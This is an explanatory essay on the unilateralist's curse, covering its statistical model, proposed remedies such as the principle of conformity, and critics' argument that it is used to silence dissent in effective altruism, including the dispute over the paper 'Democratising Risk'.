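# The Unilateralist's Curse as a Tool of Conformity and Gatekeeping

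## What the unilateralist's curse says

The unilateralist's curse is a statistical problem for groups of well-meaning people who can each take a risky step without the others' consent. Whoever rates the step most highly decides for everyone, so the group takes harmful steps more often than it should. People also use this argument about error to tell others not to act, and critics hold that doing so silences dissent and protects those who already have money and authority.

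The standard statement of the curse is in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Much of the argument over it has taken place in two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists. Effective altruism, as a former participant describes it in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, is a social movement that uses reason and evidence to help others as much as possible. The rationalists are the people around the web forum LessWrong, who were early to worry about AI. The largest funder of effective altruist work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began backing AI safety in 2015 and says it has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). On LessWrong, Hornbein observed in *The unilateralist's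 curse is mostly good* that people there bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something that might cause harm.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues open with an invented case in which a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences against a weapon of this kind, but it could also help someone build one. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the finding at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He wants the same thing as his colleagues but judges the consequences differently, and their doubts have no effect because he doesn't need their agreement.

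The arithmetic is easiest to see with yes-or-no judgements. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten sincere organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems. Each has a 90% chance of judging correctly, in a tricky case, whether an intervention would help. If the intervention would do harm and the ten judge independently, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 65%.

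Bostrom and colleagues replace the yes-or-no judgement with an estimate. There are N agents, and the step has a true value V*, positive if it serves the common good and negative if it damages it. Nobody knows V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and each agent acts if her estimate comes out above zero. Write F(d) for the probability that an error is no larger than d. When V* is negative, an agent rightly holds back so long as her error does not exceed −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody wrongly acts is therefore

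P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If a harmful step has V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though no agent has become worse at judging. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, prove that P keeps rising towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and even the largest possible error could not make the step look good.

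V* is measured in standard deviations of the agents' errors, which is easy to forget when applying the model to real decisions. A value of −1 means a harm as large as one standard deviation. At V* = −0.5, five agents take the step 84% of the time; at V* = −3 they take it less than 1% of the time. The curse is therefore a problem mainly for steps whose harm is modest compared with the spread of people's estimates. That harm can still be large in absolute terms. If competent people's estimates of a research project's effects differ by millions of lives, the curse can apply to a project that would kill a million people.

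The effect is also lopsided. For a good step with V* = +1, five agents leave it undone only if all five underrate it enough to reject it, which has about a one in ten thousand chance. Letting everyone act on their own judgement is therefore close to ideal when the step is good, and any cure for the curse has to give up some of that advantage.

### The link to auctions

Economists already knew this mechanism as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. According to a book extract in Fortune (2025), they had noticed that when their firm won an auction for drilling rights, it usually found less oil than it had hoped for. The firm won only where it bid highest, which was where its geologists were unusually optimistic. So even if its geologists were right on average, the auctions it won were a biased sample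 of those it entered. In Thaler's classroom version, a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the class. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the coins' value and the winning bid will be above it.

Bidders in an auction each want a bargain for themselves, but the unilateralist's curse arises even though everyone wants what is best for all. It doesn't require any individual to be biased either. The errors in the model are symmetric, so each agent is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it. The bias appears only at the level of the group, because whether the group acts depends on its highest estimate. With five agents and the errors above, the highest estimate is on average about 1.16 above the truth, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look mildly attractive to one of them.

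Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. As they describe the theorem, the average estimate of a group of fairly competent people with unrelated errors tends to move closer to the truth as the group grows. The highest estimate, however, moves further from the truth. A larger group therefore has better information overall but gets worse results if its members act separately.

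### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. Spoiling is the veto case, where the same problem occurs in reverse. Their remedy, the principle of conformity, applies to people in such a situation who act out of concern for the common good. Under this principle, they should become less likely to act or block alone, to the point where the curse can be expected to disappear, as judged before the outcome is known. This is milder than the name suggests, because it still allows people to act alone and requires only enough restraint to offset the statistical effect.

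The paper describes three ways to reach that level. The most obvious is for the agents to share their data and reasoning, after which they may stop disagreeing. But communication takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the action in dispute, as with the airborne virus. People also keep disagreeing after they have all seen the same facts.

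An agent who cannot consult anyone can still adjust her own estimate, like the careful bidder in economists' models of auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a dealer bidding for a raw diamond. She knows that if she wins, the other dealers all valued the stone less than she did. Robert Wilson, who shared that year's economics prize, showed that bidders in this position will bid below their own best estimate, and lower still when they are more uncertain.

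The would-be unilateralist can reason likewise. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back; if anyone else acts, the step happens regardless of what she does. So she should ask what the step is worth on the supposition that she is the most optimistic person in the group. In symbols, she works out

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) P(V*) / P(win)

where "win" means that she is the deciding agent, and she acts only if the expected value of V* under this revised distribution is positive.

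Bostrom and colleagues solve a simple version in which V* comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, so good and bad steps are equally common, and the agents' errors have the same variance. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. If all four agents adopt that threshold, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 drops from 50% to about 9%. But they also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which four agents acting on any estimate above zero would almost never do.

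When evidence is coarser, the best policy can be to randomize whether to act. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe agents who each see a red or a green light, with the green light correct 75% of the time. The agents do better if each acts on green with some probability below one than if all of them act on every green light, and that probability should fall as the group grows. People don't naturally reason this way, and Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2016 article that the full calculation will typically be infeasible.

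In the remaining approach, an agent keeps her own opinion of the step but lets the group, or someone in it, decide whether to take it. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the approach with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else abstains. This removes the curse because one person's judgement is not systematically biased towards action. A more serious option is a majority vote among those able to act, which in effect follows the middle estimate rather than the most optimistic one. Agents could also follow existing laws and customs where these would solve the problem or, when nobody can organise a vote, imagine one and act only if the step would win.

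For five agents with the same normal errors as before, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good step (V* = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgement | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All pool their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 1% |

The tallest-decides rule works even though height has nothing to do with wisdom, and letting the youngest decide would work equally well. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to defer to people because they are senior, well funded or well connected. Combining several independent opinions works better than letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, but an established body has this advantage only if it actually gathers such opinions. Bostrom and colleagues raise the question of who should get a vote but leave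 it open.

### What the model takes for granted

The calculation is sound, and few of the critics dispute it. They dispute whether real cases resemble it, and here five assumptions matter.

The argument assumes that the agents are all trying to serve the common good and are estimating the same quantity. If some of them hold back because the step would embarrass them or cost them money, their restraint is poor evidence that it would do harm. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that the case against unilateral action depends mostly on this assumption. The commenter also thinks it holds better among effective altruists than in most groups, because a similar idea of the common good drew them to the movement.

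Suppose five agents each have a 16% chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 58%. If all five take their view from the same expert, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance falls back to 16%. A majority vote also loses its advantage, because five copies of one opinion are right no more often than the original. Real groups lie somewhere between these extremes, so an agent who treats her colleagues as fully independent will overstate both the size of the curse and how strongly their agreement supports a view.

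The model assumes that the size of the group is known. The right threshold nearly doubles between two agents and four, so an agent who doesn't know how many others could take the step can't work out how much restraint she should exercise. The model also counts only agents who have considered the step and estimated its value, so people who never thought of it don't count as having rejected it.

The unilateralist's curse assumes that any one actor can bring about the outcome alone, and that it makes no difference which one. A founder who needs investors, staff and a licence does not fit this assumption, because other people have to share her optimism before she can act. Even the best-known historical example fits it imperfectly. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released English rabbits in Australia in 1859 when, they write, many others could have done so. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues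 (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, used genetic evidence to trace the invasion to his consignment of 24 animals. But other settlers had imported rabbits at least 90 times between the first arrivals in 1788 and Austin's consignment, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, and none of those importations led to an invasion. The earlier animals were mostly domestic, while some of Austin's were wild, and Alves and colleagues think the wild ancestry made the difference. Austin's decision was enough to do enormous damage, but the case is weaker as an example of an optimist overriding cautious peers, and the harm depended heavily on whose rabbits were released.

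Finally, the model assumes that nothing other than their own judgment discourages agents from acting alone, so anyone who thinks the step worthwhile takes it. In practice, an agent may also fear for her job or reputation, and that fear may already cancel some or all of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make matters worse in a group that is already too cautious, and that it is far from clear whether general obedience to it would have improved history.

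## The case for restraint

Bostrom and colleagues concede a good deal about history, but they still think there is a prima facie case for their principle. They think people should follow it wherever the curse's push towards acting is stronger than the other pressures holding people back. They suspect this is now true of science. Before the Enlightenment, scholars had strong reasons not to contradict the Church, whereas scientists today win prizes for being original and first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, new technologies and areas with little regulation.

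The case for restraint also assumes that people left to themselves act too readily, and some experimental evidence supports this. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose an outcome had the same goal but different information about whether the outcome would serve it. Participants often went ahead when the outcome looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes declined to act even when acting looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. But when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced the excess.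 The evidence is therefore weakest for cases like the airborne HIV variant, where a small group knows it faces a grave decision.

### Reasoning from others' inaction

A person who can act alone has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's authority or approval. Like a careful bidder, she can reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, develops this argument using results that the game theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998.

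The post turns the HIV example into a game. Each of n scientists decides whether to write the paper without knowing what the others think, and it is published if at least one of them writes it. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist has a private impression of which it is, and that impression is correct with probability p. They all want the same result.

Suppose they all follow the obvious rule and write whenever their own impression is favourable. Take a scientist whose impression is favourable. If a colleague writes the paper, her own choice makes no difference. If no colleague writes it, then under the obvious rule all n − 1 of them must have had unfavourable impressions. Bayes' rule gives the chance that publication is good in that case:

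P(good | only she is favourable) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

A scientist who favors speaking changes the outcome only if all the others stay silent. If three scientists are each right 75% of the time and the other two judge that silence is better, the chance that she is right is 25%. With 15 scientists, it is less than one in a million. She should therefore stay silent, even though nobody has told her anything. The obvious rule, that each scientist acts on her own judgment, is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no one can gain by departing alone), because she does better by abandoning it if the others follow it.

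Having everyone stay silent doesn't work either. Her colleagues can make the same argument for silence, and if they all stay silent whatever their impressions, she learns nothing about the paper from their silence. She then has no reason to distrust her own favourable impression, so she should write. But if everyone reasons that way, they are all following the obvious rule again.

The post escapes the loop by letting the scientists randomise. Those with unfavourable impressions stay silent, and those with favourable ones write with some probability r. In equilibrium, r makes a favourable scientist indifferent between writing and silence:

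[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − rp)/(1 − r(1 − p))]^(n − 1) = 1

The first factor is the odds that publication is good, given her own impression. The second adjusts for her colleagues' silence, which counts against publication, but less than before, because some of them may also have had favourable impressions. For 15 scientists whose impressions are 75% accurate, r is about 15%.

Randomising works much better than acting on every favourable impression, but it is still not very good. When publication would do harm, 15 scientists who act on every favourable impression publish about 99% of the time. If they randomise, they publish about 43% of the time, but they also fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. As the group grows, these figures level off at about 42% and 19%, so adding more people no longer makes a harmful publication nearly certain. If the 15 decide by majority vote, they are wrong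 less than 2% of the time in either kind of case. Even if they choose one scientist by lot and let her decide, the error rate is 25%, slightly better than the average of the two error rates for randomising.

The calculation also shows that caution can suppress good papers. Suppose the scientists think a wrongful publication is a little over twice as bad as a wrongful silence, so each wants to publish only if she is at least 70% sure it would be good. In a large group, the chance of publishing a harmful paper drops to about 12%, but the chance of suppressing a good one rises to about 69%. If the harm is small compared with the benefit, the same reasoning favours acting. The post mentions three agents with 60% accurate impressions who would publish on a 10% chance of doing good. An agent who favoured publishing and knew that both colleagues disagreed would still put the chance at 40%, so she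 should publish.

A careful agent can therefore correct for the curse without obeying anyone. How much of the loss she can avoid depends on how detailed her information is. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gave rough figures in a mailing-list message, *Unilateralist* (2012), for five agents who have numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no impressions. He measured the loss under each rule against the choices of someone who knew the true value. One agent deciding alone loses about half as much as five who each act on their own estimate. If all five raise their threshold for action to correct for the curse, the loss halves again, and a majority vote halves it once more. People who never speak to each other can thus avoid about three quarters of the loss on these figures. Sandberg still ranked talking and deciding jointly first among his remedies, and deferring to a consensus last.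 He also admitted that he intuitively disliked a conclusion that favoured consensus over "striking out gloriously individually".

An agent who corrects for the curse without coordinating with the others needs to know how they behave, which is a serious difficulty in practice. Their inaction is strong evidence against the step if they act on every favourable impression, but much weaker evidence if they are already holding back because they have heard of the curse. An agent who mistakes the second case for the first will be too cautious. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research on federal auctions in which firms bid impressively rationally, and on experimental juries in which individuals partly followed the theory. Lewis and colleagues' participants did worse. The firms may have had more practice, but it would still be unwise to assume that most people make the correction unprompted.

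### Checking and deciding with others

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the argument to a movement that is still small. In its example, AI companies announce systems that are much more likely than earlier ones to deserve moral consideration, and ten organisations must each decide whether to bring the issue into national politics now. Waiting would give the science time to develop and would probably lead to better policy, but that policy might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Nine correctly decide to wait, but the tenth, which has the same goals and is just as reliable, goes ahead. Even if each organisation is 90% reliable, it is more likely than not that at least one of the ten will make a mistake.

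The essay argues that reality is likely to be worse than this. People tend to overrate their own ideas. Organisations also differ in reliability and caution, and the less reliable and less cautious ones will act alone more often. They may also carry out the plan badly, so the harm depends partly on who acts.

The simplest remedy is for an organisation to consider whether others have already had its idea and, if so, why none of them acted on it. It can also ask them directly. A more demanding remedy is red teaming, in which people look for flaws in a plan before it is carried out. The essay supposes that internal and external red teaming together would cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, which would raise the chance that all ten judge correctly from about 35% to about 74%. These error rates are assumptions, so the example shows only how much red teaming could help. If it does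 improve judgement, organisations will approve fewer bad plans and also reject fewer good ones, whereas a stricter standard for action prevents some harmful steps but also some useful ones.

Organisations that decide together can bargain as well as vote. In another of the essay's examples, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and both would prefer patient technocratic work to seeing the two campaigns run at once. They can agree to do that work without either changing its mind about which campaign is better.

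An organisation that can't consult anyone can set itself a stricter standard, and it can also use others' inaction to judge its timing. If it would launch a campaign long before any of its peers, that is some evidence that it is moving too early. The closer its launch date is to when the others would act, the less it needs to discount its own judgment. For many projects, the argument therefore supports delay rather than abandonment.

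The essay allows that acting alone can be good when the harm would be minor and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the costs and everyone shares the benefits. It also warns that needing a partner doesn't remove the problem, because if any two advocates out of many can start a premature movement, it takes only two who are unusually optimistic.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Acting is often harder to reverse than not acting, though the basic model treats the two as equally final. Someone who holds back today may still be able to act next year. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, develop this point for the effective altruism movement. They define the option value of a choice as the expected value of having it available, and the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of going back.

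They give three examples: allying the movement with a political party, growing it large, and relaxing its standards of honesty and rigour. An apolitical movement can become political fairly easily, so it keeps most of the opportunities open to political movements. A political movement that wants to recruit widely may be unable to shed its political associations. Losing flexibility could be especially harmful for effective altruists, because they want to be able to move to better causes as they find them.

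Irreversibility gives a reason to wait only if people can learn something in the meantime. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that irreversibility doesn't matter when you already know which course is best or can never find out. The argument for waiting is strongest when research or a small trial could settle some of the uncertainty. Even then, a large enough expected benefit can justify an irreversible step.

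The curse makes irreversible decisions more dangerous when one member can make them for everyone. Of the three examples, Schubert and Garfinkel think this is most likely for honesty and integrity, since a small group's misconduct can permanently damage the whole movement's reputation. It is less likely for growth, because a single organisation probably couldn't enlarge the movement if the rest resisted. The two arguments for caution therefore overlap only partly, since a decision can be hard to reverse even when no member can make it alone.

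They also make a more general argument about how movements drift. If a movement keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some small minimum, then a movement that survives long enough will almost certainly take it. At 2% a year, the chance of taking it within 50 years is about 64%. This is true even if the step is a bad idea and most members think so every year. The argument depends on the minimum, however, and a movement that grew steadily more careful might never take the step.

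A later post, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, accepts the reasoning but says people often apply it too crudely. Reversibility is a matter of degree. Delaying a good project usually loses some of its benefit, and the opportunity may disappear, as when a government settles a policy before anyone has tried to influence it. Delay is worthwhile only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial. According to the post, it is still often worth avoiding or delaying actions that look risky, or consulting others about them. But anyone who asks a colleague to wait on these grounds should be able to say what they might learn by waiting.

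### Why shared aims matter

Effective altruists are unusually well placed to use the principle because they largely share the same aims. A company may decline to build something because it sees no profit in it, but when an altruist's peers decline, they are judging the same thing she is.

Shared aims also make the remedies easier to accept. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of a wider problem, in which one party harms others without their consent. In the wider problem the parties may want different things, so pooling information or taking a vote may not produce a result they all have reason to accept. But an optimist who shares the others' aims damages her own cause by going ahead, so she has reason to give up some independence for a procedure that serves that cause better.

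According to the essay, many advocates will share the aim of reducing the suffering of digital minds on a large scale. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept or how to weigh present harm against future harm, and some of what the model treats as error may be this kind of disagreement. People who share aims may also share sources and assumptions, in which case each additional person who holds back adds less evidence.

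### Restraint in action and freedom of thought

In *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, Hornbein mildly charges the principle with silencing people. Defenders answer that it restrains action and leaves people free to think and argue. The first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, sharing data and reasoning, requires more discussion. If discussion fails, they ask people to defer only in how they act, and they say explicitly that nobody has to defer in forming her beliefs.

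In the LessWrong game, a scientist with a favourable impression still believes there is a 75% chance that publication would be good, and she can say so while declining to publish. The accuracy of a majority vote among 15 scientists depends on their opinions being independent. If they all copied one respected colleague, the error rate would rise from under 2% to 25%. A group that follows the principle properly therefore has a strong reason to hear from its dissenters.

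People who pass the idea on do not always keep this distinction. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse*, a reference entry on the main discussion site for effective altruists, lists a norm of deferring to other members' beliefs or actions among the remedies, but deferring to their beliefs would spoil the vote. The defenders' answer also doesn't cover cases where speaking is itself the action in dispute. An organisation that agrees to keep digital minds out of national politics for now can still argue inside the movement that the time has come, but it can't put that argument to voters without breaking the agreement.

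## The case that the argument enforces conformity

Defenders of restraint say people can keep their opinions but should give up some freedom to act on them. In *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, David Hornbein argues that even this usually does more harm than good. He doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he thinks people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, and that a principle of further restraint would mostly hinder progress.

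Some of those reasons are psychological. Hornbein mentions loyalty to friends and group, and the reflex Solomon Asch found in the 1950s, when people in his experiments went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. Others are punishments, ranging from execution and prison down to lawsuits and the withholding of acclaim, funding and promotion. He thinks the most important obstacle is that better ways of doing things are very hard to find.

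Hornbein believes that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. He makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but thinks people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. He therefore wants anyone trying to stop an action to argue about the specific harm it would do, rather than rely on "vague heuristics" that encourage people to defer.

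Hornbein asserts this balance of benefits and harms without measuring it, and his examples support it less well than they seem to. He names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a missile warning was false; Oskar Schindler, who protected Jewish workers from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Schindler and Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, so the curse hardly applies to them. Petrov held back an alarm, which is closer to blocking an action than to taking one. Semmelweis fits best, because the doctors who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live, but a hospital could try handwashing and then stop. The principle of conformity, as the paper defines it, would have forbidden little of this. However, Hornbein describes the curse as applying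 to actions taken "without the consent of society at large", which covers far more than the paper does. If the people around him use the idea that loosely, his examples are fair.

His remark about weapons is hasty. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' own examples, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation in 1979 because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

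The demand for specific harms is harder to fault, though it goes a little too far. Other people's inaction can count against a plan even when nobody can say what is wrong with it. With the airborne virus, spelling out the harm might be dangerous. But if a colleague has read the plan, can speak freely, and still can't name anything it would damage, the curse gives her only a general reason for caution, which she could raise against almost any plan.

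### The concession about history

Hornbein builds on the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history may not support their principle. They write that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks, dissidents and visionaries who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to suppress them.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. They presume that most of the other people with clearance to read the documents did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet.

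The 2013 working paper contained a more awkward example. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that their principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". Hornbein correctly says that the 2016 version kept Ellsberg and dropped Galileo, who no longer appears in the main text. The main text also omits quotations from Thomas Huxley and J. B. S. Haldane on progress as defiance of authority, but the general concession survives almost word for word.

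Galileo may not have been a good example anyway. The working paper questions in a note whether many others could have done what he did, and whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. A commenter on Hornbein's post raises the second doubt about both Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, arguing that the Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers and that most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in what they revealed. If so, neither Galileo nor Ellsberg was in a unilateralist situation, and the principle did not require either of them to hold back. This defends the principle in theory, but it would have been less use to Ellsberg at the time, since officials who want to keep a secret usually say, and often believe, that they are serving the common good.

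The published article also makes a larger cut, to a second objection discussed in the working paper, that the principle might help groups that are already powerful to coordinate and so become more powerful still. The working paper gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which any of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as he sees fit, whatever his peers think. The working paper also discussed Ellsberg here, because the people likely to be keenest on disclosure, such as the American public and opponents of the war, were in no position to make it. The published article moves him to the discussion of history and leaves out the mafia example and the general point about power, though it adds a sentence warning that deference to existing institutions may mean deference to biased procedures or agents. Papers are shortened for many reasons,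 but this cut removed the objection closest to the one that critics now make.

### How well the replies work

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget many who were wrong. Hornbein's list of heroes has this weakness. But the record also omits good ideas that people were too frightened to publish. Bostrom and colleagues add that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme, which doesn't help their case much. If one maverick in ten does 100 units of good and the other nine do 5 units of harm each, the ten together leave the world 55 units better off.

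Another suggested reply is to redraw the group whose votes count. If outsiders had a vote, many might have backed Ellsberg. But outsiders hadn't read the Pentagon Papers, and showing them the papers was the step in dispute. For the airborne virus, the working paper proposes that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. Ellsberg could have done the same, but he would have been guessing the votes of a group he had chosen himself. A more cautious colleague could choose a different group and get the opposite answer. This reply allows for Ellsberg's leak, but it makes the principle much less definite.

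The best reply is that the curse may have done good by accident. If scholars in past ages deferred too much to authority, an extra push towards acting alone would have moved them closer to the right level. This explains the history and leaves the mathematics intact, but it also concedes much of Hornbein's case. The working paper accepts that if pressure to defer still operates, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Anyone who invokes the curse today would then need some reason to think that the person she is warning isn't already too inhibited. Hornbein and the working paper disagree about how strong that pressure still is, and neither measures it.

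The working paper also replies that defiance may have been a bad bet that happened to pay off, just as a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll can still win. The article omits this reply. It would be odd for bad bets to keep winning for centuries, but the working paper notes that these may not have been separate bets. Everyone who defied authority for the sake of science may in effect have held a share in one large bet on innovation. That is possible, but it makes history weak evidence for either side, because a single bet can't show whether defiance or conformity is the better policy.

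### From valid argument to means of control

A critic can accept the whole model and still worry about people with authority using it on people without any. For example, a junior researcher might want to publish a criticism of her field's main funder, and a senior colleague, who may be entirely sincere, might warn her about the curse.

Someone who cites the unilateralist's curse to warn a researcher against publishing a paper needs no evidence about the paper itself. The curse depends on how many people could act and how widely their estimates vary, so the same warning could be given about an excellent paper or a terrible one. The researcher can't answer by defending the paper, because the warning doesn't criticise it. If she says she is confident that publishing it will do good, the critic can reply that the most optimistic person is always confident of that.

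The warning also carries very little risk for him. If she drops the paper, nobody will find out whether it would have done good, so he cannot be proved wrong in public. If she publishes and it goes badly, he can say he warned her. Naming a specific harm would at least have put his reputation at risk, because other people could have checked the claim.

Someone using the argument to discourage a researcher from publishing a paper can point out that many others could have written a similar one and none did. How much this should worry her depends on why they didn't. Suppose there are ten such colleagues, and that each of them, like her, has an independent 75% chance of judging correctly whether the paper would do good. If good and bad papers are equally common, her own favourable impression has a 75% chance of being right. If every colleague who shared that impression would have published, their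 silence lowers the chance to about one in 20,000. But if fear for their jobs would have stopped nine in ten of those who agreed with her, the same silence lowers it only to about 64%. An outside observer can't tell these situations apart, and anyone who treats silence as disagreement will always assume the first. Bostrom and colleagues come close to doing this when they presume that Ellsberg's peers opposed a leak, since those peers also had reason to fear for their careers and possibly to fear prison.

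Whoever already runs things usually also decides which steps count as unilateral. If a funder launches a programme after talking to its staff and advisers, people will probably say it consulted widely. A critic who has talked to just as many people can still seem to be acting alone if none of them holds a senior post. One commenter on Hornbein's post imagines a population in which 90% follow one religion and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Any action the guru approves of looks multilateral, and any he opposes looks unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different gods and gurus and all agree that he is wrong. Their agreement is better evidence because they reached it separately. The forecaster Nuño Sempere goes further and accuses effective altruism's leaders of expecting the rank and file to heed the curse while taking large risks themselves.

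The curse may also apply to the senior colleague, because when any one person can veto a paper, the most pessimistic person decides. If ten senior people can each stop a paper, and their errors follow the same normal distribution as before, at least one of them will stop a paper worth +1 about 82% of the time. An objector who takes the argument seriously should therefore ask whether he is the only person who wants to block the paper, just as he asks the author whether she is the only one who wants to publish it.

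If the researcher gives in, the field looks slightly more unanimous, and the next person with doubts will seem even more isolated. This frustrates the commenter who imagined the guru, because agreement is strong evidence only when people have seriously considered that the group might be wrong, and those who worry about the curse will want to discourage that. The commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. This advice protects dissent only if nobody treats speaking as acting.

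### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Critics of effective altruism often cite a dispute over a paper that some reviewers did not want published. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised what it called the techno-utopian approach, the dominant way of studying threats to humanity's survival. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They traced the approach largely to Bostrom's early work and argued that it rests on moral views few people hold, such as the view that a future without great technological progress would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They also pointed out how much of the field's money came from a few very rich donors. Cremer's institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

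They wanted researchers to separate the science of extinction from the ethics of the far future, state their moral assumptions openly, and recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. They also wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks, to judge the field's policy recommendations.

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post that December, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers, she wrote, argued with care and improved the paper, while others accused the pair of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Some said that the community already welcomed criticism and that no techno-utopian approach existed, and then, by her account, tried to prevent publication, largely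 because they feared offending funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, told the pair privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from bodies such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified. She also said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

She also reported that many effective altruists had privately thanked the authors for writing something they would not have dared to write themselves. Some had reached the same conclusions independently but asked not to be named. If her report is accurate, their public silence was not evidence that they disagreed.

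The demands in her post went beyond those in the paper. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over how funds are distributed. She also wanted it to make funding decisions transparent and label less information as hazardous.

The funders who replied were conciliatory. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism. A grant-maker whom others in the thread call Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. Another commenter said whoever had predicted funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

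Other readers criticized the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi found it poorly argued and said it ignored obvious replies, such as the case for speeding up safe technologies relative to dangerous ones. Rubi added that if wrong arguments would do harm when believed, it was "not only the right but the responsibility of funders to reduce their reach". Rubi later explained that this was a general point about not paying to promote bad ideas, and that the paper did not justify cutting anyone's funding. Several people objected anyway. One said that people should argue against bad ideas, not suppress them. Another replied that this could hardly apply to instructions for making biological weapons.

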